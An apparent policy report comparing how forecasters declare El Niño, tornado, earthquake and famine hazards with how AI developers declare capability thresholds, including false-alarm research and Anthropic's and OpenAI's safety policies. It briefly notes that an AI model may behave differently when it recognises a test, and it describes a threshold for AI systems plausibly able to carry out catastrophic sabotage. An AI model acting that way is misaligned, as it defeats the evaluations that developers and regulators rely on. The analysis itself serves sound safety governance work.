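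The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Alert System*, named for the El Niño–Southern Oscillation cycle, sets three requirements for an El Niño advisory. The sea surface in the Niño-3.4 region of the central Pacific must have been at least 0.5 °C warmer than average for one month. Forecasters must expect the three-month average to reach the same threshold. The atmosphere must also have responded in the way typical of El Niño. In October 2026, according to NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Conditions and Alerts* (2026), that response included low-level westerly winds, extra rain over the central and eastern Pacific, and less rain over Indonesia. Wind and rainfall data don't come from sea thermometers, so a fault in the temperature record is unlikely to produce a false advisory on its own.

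Since February 2026 the centre has measured warmth relative to the rest of the tropics. It subtracts the average departure across the tropical oceans from the departure in Niño-3.4, then rescales the result. *Public Information Statement 26-05* (Timofeyeva, 2026) describes this method and the test for entering an event in the historical record, which requires the three-month index to be above 0.5 °C in at least five consecutive overlapping seasons (April–June, May–July and so on).

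In the terms used for AI thresholds, a watch is a forecast, an advisory is close to a provisional declaration, and the five-season test is confirmation. The advisory depends on expert judgment about the atmosphere and the months ahead, so the centre can issue it early. Confirmation takes months, but anyone with the published figures can check it by counting. A final advisory means that a real El Niño has ended, not that the centre has withdrawn its declaration.

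The 2026 event went from watch to advisory in three months. According to the *ENSO Forecast* from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, the Climate Prediction Center issued an El Niño watch on 12 March, when a La Niña advisory was still in force and the centre still favoured neutral conditions through May–July. Its April *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) put the chance of El Niño in May–July at 61%, and by 14 May the centre had raised it to 82%. It issued the El Niño advisory on 11 June, according to *El Niño develops, NOAA estimates 63% chance of a very strong event* (2026) from the natural-hazards news site The Watchers.

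*El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities*, by the meteorologist Jan Null, lists index values of 0.5, 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0 °C for the five seasons from April–June to August–October. Null counts seasons at or above 0.5 °C, so by his rule the fifth reading confirmed the event in early November, five months after the advisory. NOAA's historical rule requires more than 0.5 °C, so the first season may not count. In that case, confirmation has to wait for the September–November figure in December. The latest readings are also provisional, and The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA's index* (2026) notes that they can change for up to two months after NOAA posts them. With the index at 2.0 °C, the outcome is not in serious doubt, but the difference between "at least" and "more than" could determine whether a weaker event is confirmed.

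An El Niño watch in 2012 ended without an El Niño. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Cycle* (2012) still showed the watch in force on 5 November, but three days later the centre set the alert status to "Not Active". Insurance Journal (2012) quotes the centre as explaining that the chance of El Niño had decreased, though it "cannot be ruled out during the next few months". The centre's seasonal record, *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season*, now shows that the index peaked that year at 0.4 °C, 0.1 °C below the El Niño threshold.

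So the centre dropped its watch while saying that it could not rule out El Niño. Under a rule-out standard, it would have had to keep the watch. It's also hard to call the 2012 watch a mistake, because a watch means only that conditions favour El Niño. To judge how reliable watches are, one would have to check how often El Niño followed many of them.

A change in the measuring method can alter that count. When NOAA applied the relative index to past years, three weak El Niño winters (1958–59, 2014–15 and 2019–20) dropped out of the record and one (1992–93) was added, according to the National Weather Service's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026). By October 2026 the index used a newer version of the sea-temperature data, and Null's count again included 1958–59 and 2014–15 as El Niño winters. The 2014–15 winter changed because of a single season, January–March 2015, whose index value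 is 0.4 °C with the older data and 0.5 °C with the newer.

A count of past false alarms could therefore have changed twice within a year, even though the facts about the Pacific in 2015 stayed the same. NOAA handled this well. It listed the winters whose classification changed and still updates the old index, so outsiders can tell whether a change came from a new measuring method or a corrected mistake.

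Australia's Bureau of Meteorology attached a probability to each stage of its El Niño outlook. In 2019, it announced in *ENSO Outlook decreases to El Nino WATCH; positive Indian Ocean Dipole possible* that it had lowered its public dial from "alert", meaning a chance of around 70%, to "watch", meaning around 50%, or roughly twice the normal likelihood. To choose a stage, its climatologists checked whether the usual precursors had appeared in the ocean and atmosphere, and counted how many of eight international climate models predicted an event. From "watch", the dial could stay there, move up to "alert" or return to "inactive".

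The Bureau of Meteorology stopped issuing watch and alert statements in December 2024, according to its *Climate service announcements*, though it still reports on ocean conditions. Outsiders can check the probability stated in the bureau's watches by seeing whether about half of them led to an El Niño. An American watch has no fixed probability, but NOAA publishes a new one every month, and these monthly figures are more informative than two fixed levels.

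The two countries also use different thresholds. The World Meteorological Organization's *Understanding ENSO Indices* (2026) gives Australia's as 0.8 °C and the US's as 0.5 °C. NOAA's record includes an El Niño in the winter of 2018–19, yet the Australian bureau was still estimating the chance that one would form during 2019. Two AI developers could likewise reach different verdicts on equally capable models without either making an error.

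### Tornadoes

Tornado forecasters have minutes to decide, and the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* notes that scientists don't completely understand how and why tornadoes form. The US National Weather Service issues a warning when radar shows strong rotation inside a storm, or when a tornado has been seen. The text of the warning labels its source as "radar indicated" or "observed". (Forecasters can also use the second label when radar picks up debris in the air.)

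A radar-indicated warning is a provisional declaration, and a sighting confirms it. The instruction in either case is to take shelter at once. Forecasters can change the label while the warning is in force, or cancel the warning early if the storm weakens. Otherwise it expires, usually in under an hour. If forecasters waited for sightings, they would raise far fewer false alarms, but the people nearest the tornado would get no notice.

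The Weather Service publishes two measures of how well its tornado warnings work. The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that occurred with a warning in force. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings with no tornado. Over the past decade or so, detection has been roughly 60% and the false alarm ratio roughly 70%. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* reports about 2,900 warnings a year, so around 2,000 of them would be false alarms.

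The false alarm ratio is easy to confuse with a test's false-positive rate. The tornado figure of 70% corresponds to the 81% of provisional declarations that were false in the earlier invented example, not to the screening test's false-positive rate of 20%. The Weather Service can't easily calculate a false-positive rate for tornado warnings, because it would have to count all the storms that forecasters examined and correctly decided not to warn about.

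Without better instruments or methods, forecasters can reduce false alarms only by missing more events, and can miss fewer events only by raising more false alarms. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that the Weather Service had met its goal for the false alarm ratio in nine of twelve years, but had consistently missed its goals for detection and for how far ahead it warns. If the agency had reported only its false alarms, it would have looked successful. These results could mean that forecasters had become more reluctant to warn, or only that officials had set an easy goal for false alarms and hard ones for the rest.

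Even in these statistics, a correct warning can be recorded as a false alarm. The Weather Service checks its warnings against spotters' reports and damage surveys, but a tornado that crosses empty land at night may go unseen and leave no damage to survey.

### The Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough runs along Japan's southern Pacific coast, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another and causes some of the country's largest earthquakes. Japan's Extra Information system, in use since May 2019, tells people when the risk of an earthquake there is higher than usual. The Cabinet Office's *Learn more about Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* states that science can't currently predict an earthquake's time, place and size.

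The first stage is an investigation. According to Hamamatsu City, one of the places at risk, an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more in the area or abnormal activity in the plates triggers it. The Japan Meteorological Agency announces the investigation, and an expert panel then assesses what happened. Safety tips' *When Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information is issued* tells visitors to Japan that this stage requires no specific action from them.

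The investigation leads to one of three announcements. The agency issues a "megathrust earthquake alert" if an earthquake of about magnitude 8 has ruptured part of the plate boundary, because the rest may rupture too. It issues an advisory after a smaller but still major earthquake, or when the plates are slipping unusually. Otherwise it declares the investigation over.

The alert stage is based on very few cases. The Cabinet Office built its scenario for a partial rupture on the two most recent pairs of great earthquakes. In 1854 the second earthquake came about 32 hours after the first, so a week of precautions would have covered it. After the first earthquake of the other pair, in 1944, a week of precautions would have ended about two years before the second, in 1946.

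Japan issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu that day. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the advisory would probably last a week. According to the Associated Press (2024), the agency put the long-run chance of a magnitude 8 or 9 earthquake at 70% to 80% within 30 years, and considered the chance "higher than normal" after the Kyushu earthquake. Spread evenly over 30 years, the long-run figure is about one in 1,000 a week. Japanese officials estimated the chance for the week after the Kyushu earthquake at about one in several hundred. No giant earthquake came, and the advisory ended after a week as expected.

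With odds like these, nearly every advisory will pass without a giant earthquake. If Japan issued an advisory every ten years and one in 200 came just before a giant earthquake, the system would succeed about once every 2,000 years, too rarely for its own record to show whether the estimate is right. The estimate is based on how often large earthquakes around the world have led to larger ones within days.

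By the cost-loss rule, such a small probability can justify only measures that take little money or effort, such as checking supplies and escape routes. In August 2024, some places went further. Local authorities in Wakayama closed a beach at the height of summer, as a photograph in Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025) shows. The government had defined the trigger for an advisory more clearly than the response to one, and it planned to expand its guidelines because residents, companies and local authorities had been unsure how to respond.

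Expiry differs from every state in the earlier table of declarations. When the week ended, nobody had confirmed that a giant earthquake was coming or found that there had been no danger. Officials said residents should stay on guard after the advisory lifted. The time limit makes sense because the extra risk from one earthquake fades over days, and people can't keep up emergency precautions for years. With a time limit, the agency can also end the advisory without proving that the trough is safe, which it could never do.

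### Famine

Famine agencies have the hardest measurement problem of the four, because surveyors often can't enter the places where famine is most likely. Most agencies use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale with famine as Phase 5. Fifteen organisations and intergovernmental bodies, including the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, maintain the scale (IPC Global Partners, *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual Version 3.0*, 2019).

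The scale has three criteria for famine in an area: at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) describes the normal standard, "solid evidence", as clear and compelling evidence on all three.

Deaths are usually the hardest to measure, and many people can die before the figure is known. In a district of 100,000 people, two deaths per 10,000 per day is 20 a day. If a survey took a month to arrange, about 600 people would die before its results were available.

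The 2019 manual introduced a lower standard of evidence, which the IPC first called "Famine Likely" and now calls "famine with reasonable evidence". According to peer.eu's *New international guidelines for food security and malnutrition analysis*, it applies where a famine is likely but conditions on the ground prevent analysts from collecting enough evidence to declare one. Analysts need clear evidence that two of the three criteria have been met, and must reasonably conclude from the wider evidence that the third probably has been too. The label doesn't mean the famine is milder. As with the two kinds of tornado warning, weaker evidence changes the wording but not the urgency.

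National working groups normally carry out the analysis, but they don't make the final decision on famine. A committee of independent experts reviews any finding of famine, on either standard. According to FEWS NET (2024), the US-funded famine early-warning network, the committee also conducts a review when the analysts can't agree on whether to make such a finding.

A review of this kind took place in South Sudan in 2020. The national working group had placed Pibor County in Phase 4, "emergency". The IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) considered additional evidence and classified four western districts as Famine Likely, a finding that South Sudan's government did not endorse. The committee left the eastern districts unclassified because the evidence fell below the minimum level, and it did not treat the missing data as a sign that people there were safe.

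The dispute was partly about how far inference can replace measurement. A government has some reason to object when outsiders announce a famine without measuring all three criteria. But if a declaration always required full measurement, anyone who could keep surveyors out of a district could prevent one, and in a war that may be the party blocking the food. The lower standard removes much of this power, but it also allows some declarations that better data would overturn.

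The review process has also produced more categories than "famine" and "no famine". A table from the World Peace Foundation (2025) lists six South Sudanese cases between 2016 and 2020 under five technical labels: famine, famine with reasonable evidence, risk of famine, projection, and population in Phase 5. "Risk of famine" means that famine might happen, while "famine with reasonable evidence" means that it is probably happening already. A donor or journalist who hears one term one year and the other in another year can easily miss the difference.

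The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* counts 522 days between the first evidence of famine in Gaza in March 2024 and the official declaration on 22 August 2025. Reviews in between found uncertain death figures and mixed indicators, so the committee was not necessarily 522 days late. But assessors also faced considerable pressure. In December 2024 the US pushed for the retraction of a famine warning for northern Gaza. Israel rejected the eventual declaration, which used the reasonable-evidence standard.

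### What carries over to AI

Unlike AI developers, El Niño and tornado forecasters have a long record of similar events with known outcomes. Null's list has 28 El Niños and 26 La Niñas since 1949. The Weather Service issues an average of about eight tornado warnings a day and can usually learn soon afterwards which were right. AI developers have made only a handful of declarations, about different abilities in different models, and hardly any are known to have been right or wrong.

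No one can yet give a reliable false alarm ratio for AI thresholds. Even if developers knew for certain which declarations were false, there would be too few cases for a precise estimate. If seven out of ten provisional declarations were false, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm ratio would run from about 35% to 93%. The same 70% from a year of tornado warnings would have a margin of error of less than two percentage points, if each warning counts as an independent trial.

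Safeguards also make it harder to tell whether a declaration was correct. A tornado warning can save lives, but it doesn't affect whether the tornado comes. If a developer declares that its model may be able to help with a biological attack, restricts it, and no attack happens, the model may have been incapable, the restrictions may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Famine agencies have a similar problem because aid that arrives after a declaration lowers the death rate that a later survey finds. They can still measure hunger and malnutrition directly, whereas a developer would have to test the restricted ability itself.

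Physical hazards such as El Niño don't change when they are measured, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Of the four hazards, famine is the most like AI in this respect, because people with an interest in whether a famine is declared can control access to the evidence. Similarly, a developer that assesses its own model decides which tests to run and who else may run them.

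For these reasons the Nankai and famine systems are better guides for AI than the El Niño and tornado systems, although their records are much more limited. Japan acts on a small probability that it can't check locally, and mostly takes measures that are easy to carry out. Famine analysts measure what they can and say what they have inferred. A developer could do the same for a biological threshold, so that readers know which step to dispute. It might report that it had measured how well novices plan an attack with the model's help, but had only inferred whether they could carry out the laboratory work.

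Tornado warnings label the evidence separately from the response, and AI developers could easily do the same. If every announcement of stronger AI safeguards carried a label as plain as "radar indicated", the public would be less likely to mistake a precaution for a finding, and a later upgrade to "observed" would show that the evidence had become stronger.

Automatic expiry works poorly for AI declarations because a model keeps its abilities, whereas the extra earthquake risk fades within days. Users may even get more capability out of the model as they find better prompts and tools. If a developer's provisional declaration lapsed after a fixed time, safeguards would end without any new evidence that the model was safe. A deadline should force a decision, as in Wald's test, rather than end the safeguards by default.

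Slow confirmation is a problem too. El Niño forecasters can take five months to confirm an event because it develops over seasons and the advisory is already in force. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks. At that pace, a five-month test would still be running when the successor was due for replacement. The test could still be worth finishing, because the result would show whether the original declaration was right and begin to build the record that AI developers lack. They could build that record only if they kept the original threshold and test alongside any new ones, as NOAA does with its old index.

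Developers could adopt the famine committee's second trigger without needing better tests. A policy could require the company to send the evidence to outside reviewers whenever its own evaluators disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, instead of leaving the final determination to company officers. The reviewers would need access to the model and the right to publish their conclusion. They would also need the option, which the committee used for eastern Pibor, of finding the evidence too thin to support a classification.

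## What false alarms do to trust and response

Roulston and Smith showed that a forecaster may do better to warn less often if false alarms make people stop complying, but they had to assume how fast compliance falls. Psychologists call this fall the cry wolf effect, and researchers have tried to measure it, mostly with US tornado warnings. Casualty records suggest the effect is real, but survey results are mixed. In laboratory games, the effect is moderate, and it is smaller when people see a probability.

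### Casualty records

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) ran a regression on US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, after controlling for factors such as how often tornadoes struck, how strong they were and how much advance warning people had.

The size of the effect is less clear from later accounts. Trainor and colleagues cite a 29% to 40% increase in deaths and injuries where the ratio is high, but they take that range from a 2006 paper by the same two economists.

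This evidence is important because warnings are meant to prevent deaths and injuries. But casualty records don't show who took shelter, and Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that they measured the response to warnings only indirectly. Areas also differ in other ways, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences. Suppose a district has few storm spotters. More of its tornadoes will go unseen, so more of its correct warnings will count as false alarms. If the district is also far from a hospital, its tornadoes may kill more people even though its residents respond to warnings as well as anyone else.

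### Surveys

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, compared what people said they had done during 17 storms or warnings with their county's false alarm ratio over about three years. Between 2008 and 2010, they telephoned households in the affected counties within about a month of each event and completed 804 interviews.

People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to act. The regression implies that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective step were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. If 80% of people took some step in one county, about 77% would do so in an otherwise identical county with a ratio ten points higher.

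Yet residents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. In the regressions, the actual share of false alarms did not predict these ratings, and the ratings did not predict who took action.

This doesn't fit the simple explanation that people notice false alarms, lose faith and stop responding. Trainor and colleagues suggest that false alarms may influence behaviour even when people misjudge how common they are. But everyone in a county shares the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews provide at most 17 different values. Anything else that varied between the events, such as the strength of the tornado, could have produced the same pattern. The survey's response rate was also only 11%, and the researchers urge caution.

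Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states online in the summer of 2016. They found no relationship between a county's actual false alarm ratio and whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert. With 95% confidence, a ratio ten points higher changed the odds of acting by between a 6% fall and a 15% rise, which excludes the 18% fall found in the earlier survey.

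People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, with about 8% higher odds for every ten points on a 100-point scale. On average, respondents estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39%, but it was about 87%. As in the earlier survey, people in counties with more false alarms showed no sign of thinking they had more.

Several differences between the surveys could explain the conflict over the actual ratio:

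- Trainor's team asked about a specific event within weeks, while Lim's asked people to recall an alert that might have been much older. Faulty memories would make a real effect harder to detect.
- Ratios in the Southeast are nearly all high, and about 30% of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been a false alarm. If people stop caring about the difference between 80% and 100%, a survey there would miss an effect that exists at lower ratios.
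- County ratios are noisy. The average county in Lim's data had about 12 warnings in five years. A county where 87% of warnings are false in the long run has nearly a one-in-five chance of 12 false alarms in a row. Noise of this kind pushes an estimated effect towards zero.
- Trainor's result may come from chance differences between a small number of counties.

People who perceived higher false alarm ratios may have been more likely to take shelter because they followed warnings closely, which would also make them more likely to notice when no tornado came. If so, the finding doesn't show that false alarms make people more careful. Jauernic and van den Broeke found the opposite among Nebraska undergraduates in 2017, with those who perceived more false alarms less likely to seek shelter.

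Lim's respondents also predicted how a false alarm would affect them. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. They reported relief and gratitude when a warning proved false, and no more anger than during the warning itself. Such predictions are weak evidence of what people would do, but they suggest that a false alarm need not cause resentment when the precaution is only an hour in a basement.

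### Experiments

Laboratory researchers can set the false alarm rate themselves, which removes the problem of differences between counties. LeClerc and Joslyn did this with a road-salting game in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). In the game, 354 psychology students acted as a company that maintains a town's roads, according to a Society for Risk Analysis press release, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015). Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students also received advice from a computerised decision aid.

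At the normal level, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms, compared with 38 of 56 (68%) at a higher level. Students who received the extra false alarms followed the advice less often, trusted it less and made worse decisions. The researchers described the effect as moderate.

The students may have had some reason to discount the extra advice. If both groups faced the same weather, the 11 additional recommendations caught only two more freezes. Following them all would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000 in penalties.

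LeClerc and Joslyn found that slightly lowering the false alarm rate had no significant effect on compliance or on the quality of decisions. A very low rate made decisions worse, presumably because an aid that rarely raises a false alarm also misses freezes. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions, and it helped more than reducing false alarms did.

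*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested the effects of advice and probabilities separately. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed price for protection or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of the loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Some students saw only that chance, some saw only a recommendation, some saw both, and some neither. Protection cost 75 tokens for half of the students, so without information about the round, their best choice was to take the risk. It cost 25 tokens for the rest, whose best choice was to pay. The table gives the share of choices that matched the best action, with the 75-token group first.

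| What students saw | When the best action was to leave the default | When the best action was to keep the default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% / 28% | 77% / 70% |
| Recommendation only | 62% / 68% | 86% / 87% |
| Probability only | 88% / 94% | 81% / 78% |
| Both | 82% / 91% | 83% / 83% |

A warning usually asks people to do something other than their default. In those cases, showing people the probability worked far better than showing only a recommendation, and showing both kept most of that advantage.

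Part of the reason was a cry wolf effect. Other things being equal, each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that students would leave the default when advised to, by about 9% among those who saw only recommendations and about 5% among those who saw a probability. Wrong forecasts here include both false alarms and losses that the forecast had treated as unlikely. Bolton and Katok argue that a flat recommendation conveys false certainty, so people hold a wrong one against the forecaster more.

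### Probabilities, reasons and provisional labels

Stating a probability with a warning has fairly good experimental support, but it reduces the cry wolf effect rather than removing it. In *Weathering Climate Change*, researchers gave farmers probabilistic weather forecasts in a game with real rewards. Farmers who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

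The evidence for explaining the reasons for warnings is more mixed. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't reduce appropriate responses as long as people understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) states that warnings for hazards with high false alarm ratios become less effective over time, but it also recommends transparency to reduce scepticism.

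In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok told some students exactly how the recommendation followed from the cost, the loss and the probability. They found little evidence that this explanation could replace showing the probability itself. Someone who knows the general rule still can't tell whether today's warning rests on a 76% or a 99% chance.

None of these experiments tested the word "provisional". The best indirect evidence for such a label comes from Trainor and colleagues, who asked people to define a false alarm. Of the respondents, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause. A few in the second group accused forecasters of lying. Telling people in advance that the evidence is incomplete might move them from the second view to the first. However, respondents' definitions did not predict whether they took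 action, so a better opinion of the forecaster may not change what people do.

A label without a number is also vague, because one reader may take "provisional" to mean a 10% chance and another an 80% chance. Bolton and Katok cite Budescu and colleagues (2012), who found that people interpret forecasts more consistently when the verbal term comes with a probability range. The most defensible format for a provisional declaration is probably a recommended action, a plain label and a probability range.

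### How far this carries to AI

No published study seems to have measured how a false declaration about an AI threshold affects later responses. The tornado and laboratory results are only analogies, and they apply to some audiences better than others.

A developer's staff most closely resemble the students in the experiments. They hear each announcement and spend time and effort following the new security rules. If several declarations turn out to be false alarms, they may start to look for ways around the rules.

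Customers can't ignore a filter, but they may resent it for blocking legitimate work even if they believe the declaration. A fall in usage after a declaration is therefore not evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

Regulators can ask for the test results and question the people who ran the tests, so we can learn little about how they would respond from studies of households hearing a siren.

AI developers have also made far fewer declarations than the 100 rounds that Bolton and Katok's students played. The evidence gives a developer little reason to keep quiet about a possible crossing to save its credibility for later. Lim and colleagues similarly advise undecided forecasters to issue tornado warnings. Keeping quiet also risks losing trust, since Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

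In one respect, AI developers may find it harder to earn trust than the Weather Service, which gains nothing commercially from a tornado warning. A company that calls its model dangerously capable is also advertising the model's capability, so some people may doubt its motive from the first declaration, before any false alarm has occurred.

People in the experiments also learned quickly whether each forecast was right. The public rarely gets such feedback about tornado warnings, because the Weather Service has no routine way to tell people that a warning was false or why. This may be one reason people's impressions of the false alarm ratio have so little to do with the actual ratio. With AI, people may take the absence of a disaster as proof of a false alarm. A developer can partly correct this by announcing each confirmation or withdrawal as prominently as the original declaration and explaining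 what changed.

Stating a probability may help less in a developer's declaration than it did in Bolton and Katok's game, where the stated chance was exactly right because a computer drew each outcome from it. A developer's figure would be a judgment that depends heavily on its starting estimate. A single precise number could suggest the same false certainty that made bare recommendations fail. Giving a range, with the assumptions behind each end, would be more honest, but nobody has tested whether it would keep the benefit.

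A large developer could study part of this itself by recording how often staff follow the stricter rules after the first declaration, then checking whether the rate falls after a withdrawal and stays down at the next declaration. Counting complaints would be a poor substitute, because people can complain about a rule and still follow it.

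## Rules in AI developers' safety policies

When, if ever, an AI developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold depends first on the developer's own rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to a system of provisional declarations, because it covered cases where the company couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved partly from thresholds to regular reviews, which take place regardless of what a model can do.

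### Anthropic's rule-out standard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set out two rounds of testing. In the preliminary assessment, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through full testing. A model met this standard if its "effective compute" had increased fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated. It then had to go through full testing, which the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order for other models. Otherwise, a model needed no more tests.

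Effective compute measures an improvement in performance by the extra training computation that would have produced it. A model has four times the effective compute of an earlier one if it performs as well as the earlier model would have with four times the training computation, even if the improvement came from better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8. Together, these increase effective compute nearly 12-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes almost seven months, and the six-month period would usually end first.

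Anthropic measured the gain from the last fully tested model rather than the last release. Five upgrades that each fell well short of a factor of four could therefore exceed it together, and the fifth would then go to full testing. This guards against the "boiling frog" dynamic that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving a finished model. The case had four parts:

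- Staff mapped the most likely and most damaging kinds of misuse, and argued that they had left out none that carried substantial risk.
- They ran tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and checked that its failures didn't come from the design of the test.
- They tried to draw out the model's abilities as hard as a realistic attacker would, using fine-tuning, tools and expert prompts on a version without safety training.
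- They forecast informally how far the results might improve before the next round of full testing.

If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied this rule-out standard when it put ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4. In a footnote, it anticipated "a substantial period" in which it couldn't show that models were close to a threshold but also couldn't rule out the risk. Anthropic had therefore accepted in advance that it might have to maintain safeguards for a long time without knowing whether it needed them.

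Under Anthropic's policy, if the company couldn't put the full ASL-3 protections in place at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending requests in a sensitive field to a weaker model. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that changed customers' experience least. If no interim measure was adequate, it would take the model out of service or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

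The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before deploying the model, they had to share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. Testing and the decision were "ideally" to take about a month in total.

That month applied only to the first decision. Once Anthropic had treated a model as having crossed a threshold, it had to assess the model against the next one, to check that it didn't need ASL-4 protections as well. The company never had to find out whether the model had needed ASL-3. It had to re-approve its safeguards every year, but only on whether they were suitable and well implemented. Presumably Anthropic could withdraw a declaration by repeating the full assessment and successfully making its case, though the policy set no conditions for doing so. The policy therefore allowed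 Anthropic to leave a model in the "treated as crossed" state for as long as anyone used it.

Version 2.2 also contained an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic considered both research thresholds ruled out. Once a model could do them, the company would start testing for the research thresholds and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place.

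The original 2023 policy had set a numerical safety buffer, requiring tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer. It dropped the number in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Version 2.2 required a model to be "sufficiently" far below a threshold, but for the same reason nobody could say how far that was.

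### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 (2026) acknowledges a "zone of ambiguity", in which the company's evidence was too weak to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also concedes that Anthropic can't say in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The new version keeps capability thresholds but changes what a developer is expected to show. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model lacked an ability or else add safeguards. Anthropic now recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold "make a strong argument" that serious harm won't become significantly more likely. The argument can rest on the model's limits, its safeguards, or both. This standard is closer to a risk threshold, and a model acknowledged to be dangerous without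 its safeguards can still meet it.

However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. For chemical and biological weapons, it does promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to extend them to the most likely routes to novel weapons. Declaring that a model in the zone of ambiguity has reached the lower weapons threshold therefore changes much less than it did in 2025, because the protections and the burden they impose now apply either way.

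The definition of one new threshold sets a low standard of evidence. It covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Nobody has to establish that a system could succeed. A developer can stay below the threshold only by showing that such sabotage isn't plausible, which amounts to a rule-out standard.

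Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models, plus any internal ones that pose significant additional risks, such as models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. In the reports, Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, which makes public how it weighs false alarms against missed crossings. But at the late-2026 pace of about one new model every ten weeks, at least one will probably appear between reports.

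Anthropic has revised the policy several times since:

- Version 3.1 (April 2026) reworded the threshold for automating AI research.
- Version 3.2 (also April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (May) changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and refined how the company updates its assessment of a single model between reports.

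Anthropic said the weapons change was meant to track the threat of concern more closely. Version 2.2 had described a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In version 3.0, the same row described weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 introduced the third wording in little more than a year, so "not crossed" findings from that period are hard to compare.

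### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition sets the severity part of a risk threshold, but OpenAI gives no maximum probability for such harm.

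Each field has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel biological weapon. A model that reaches the High level in weapons or cyber needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

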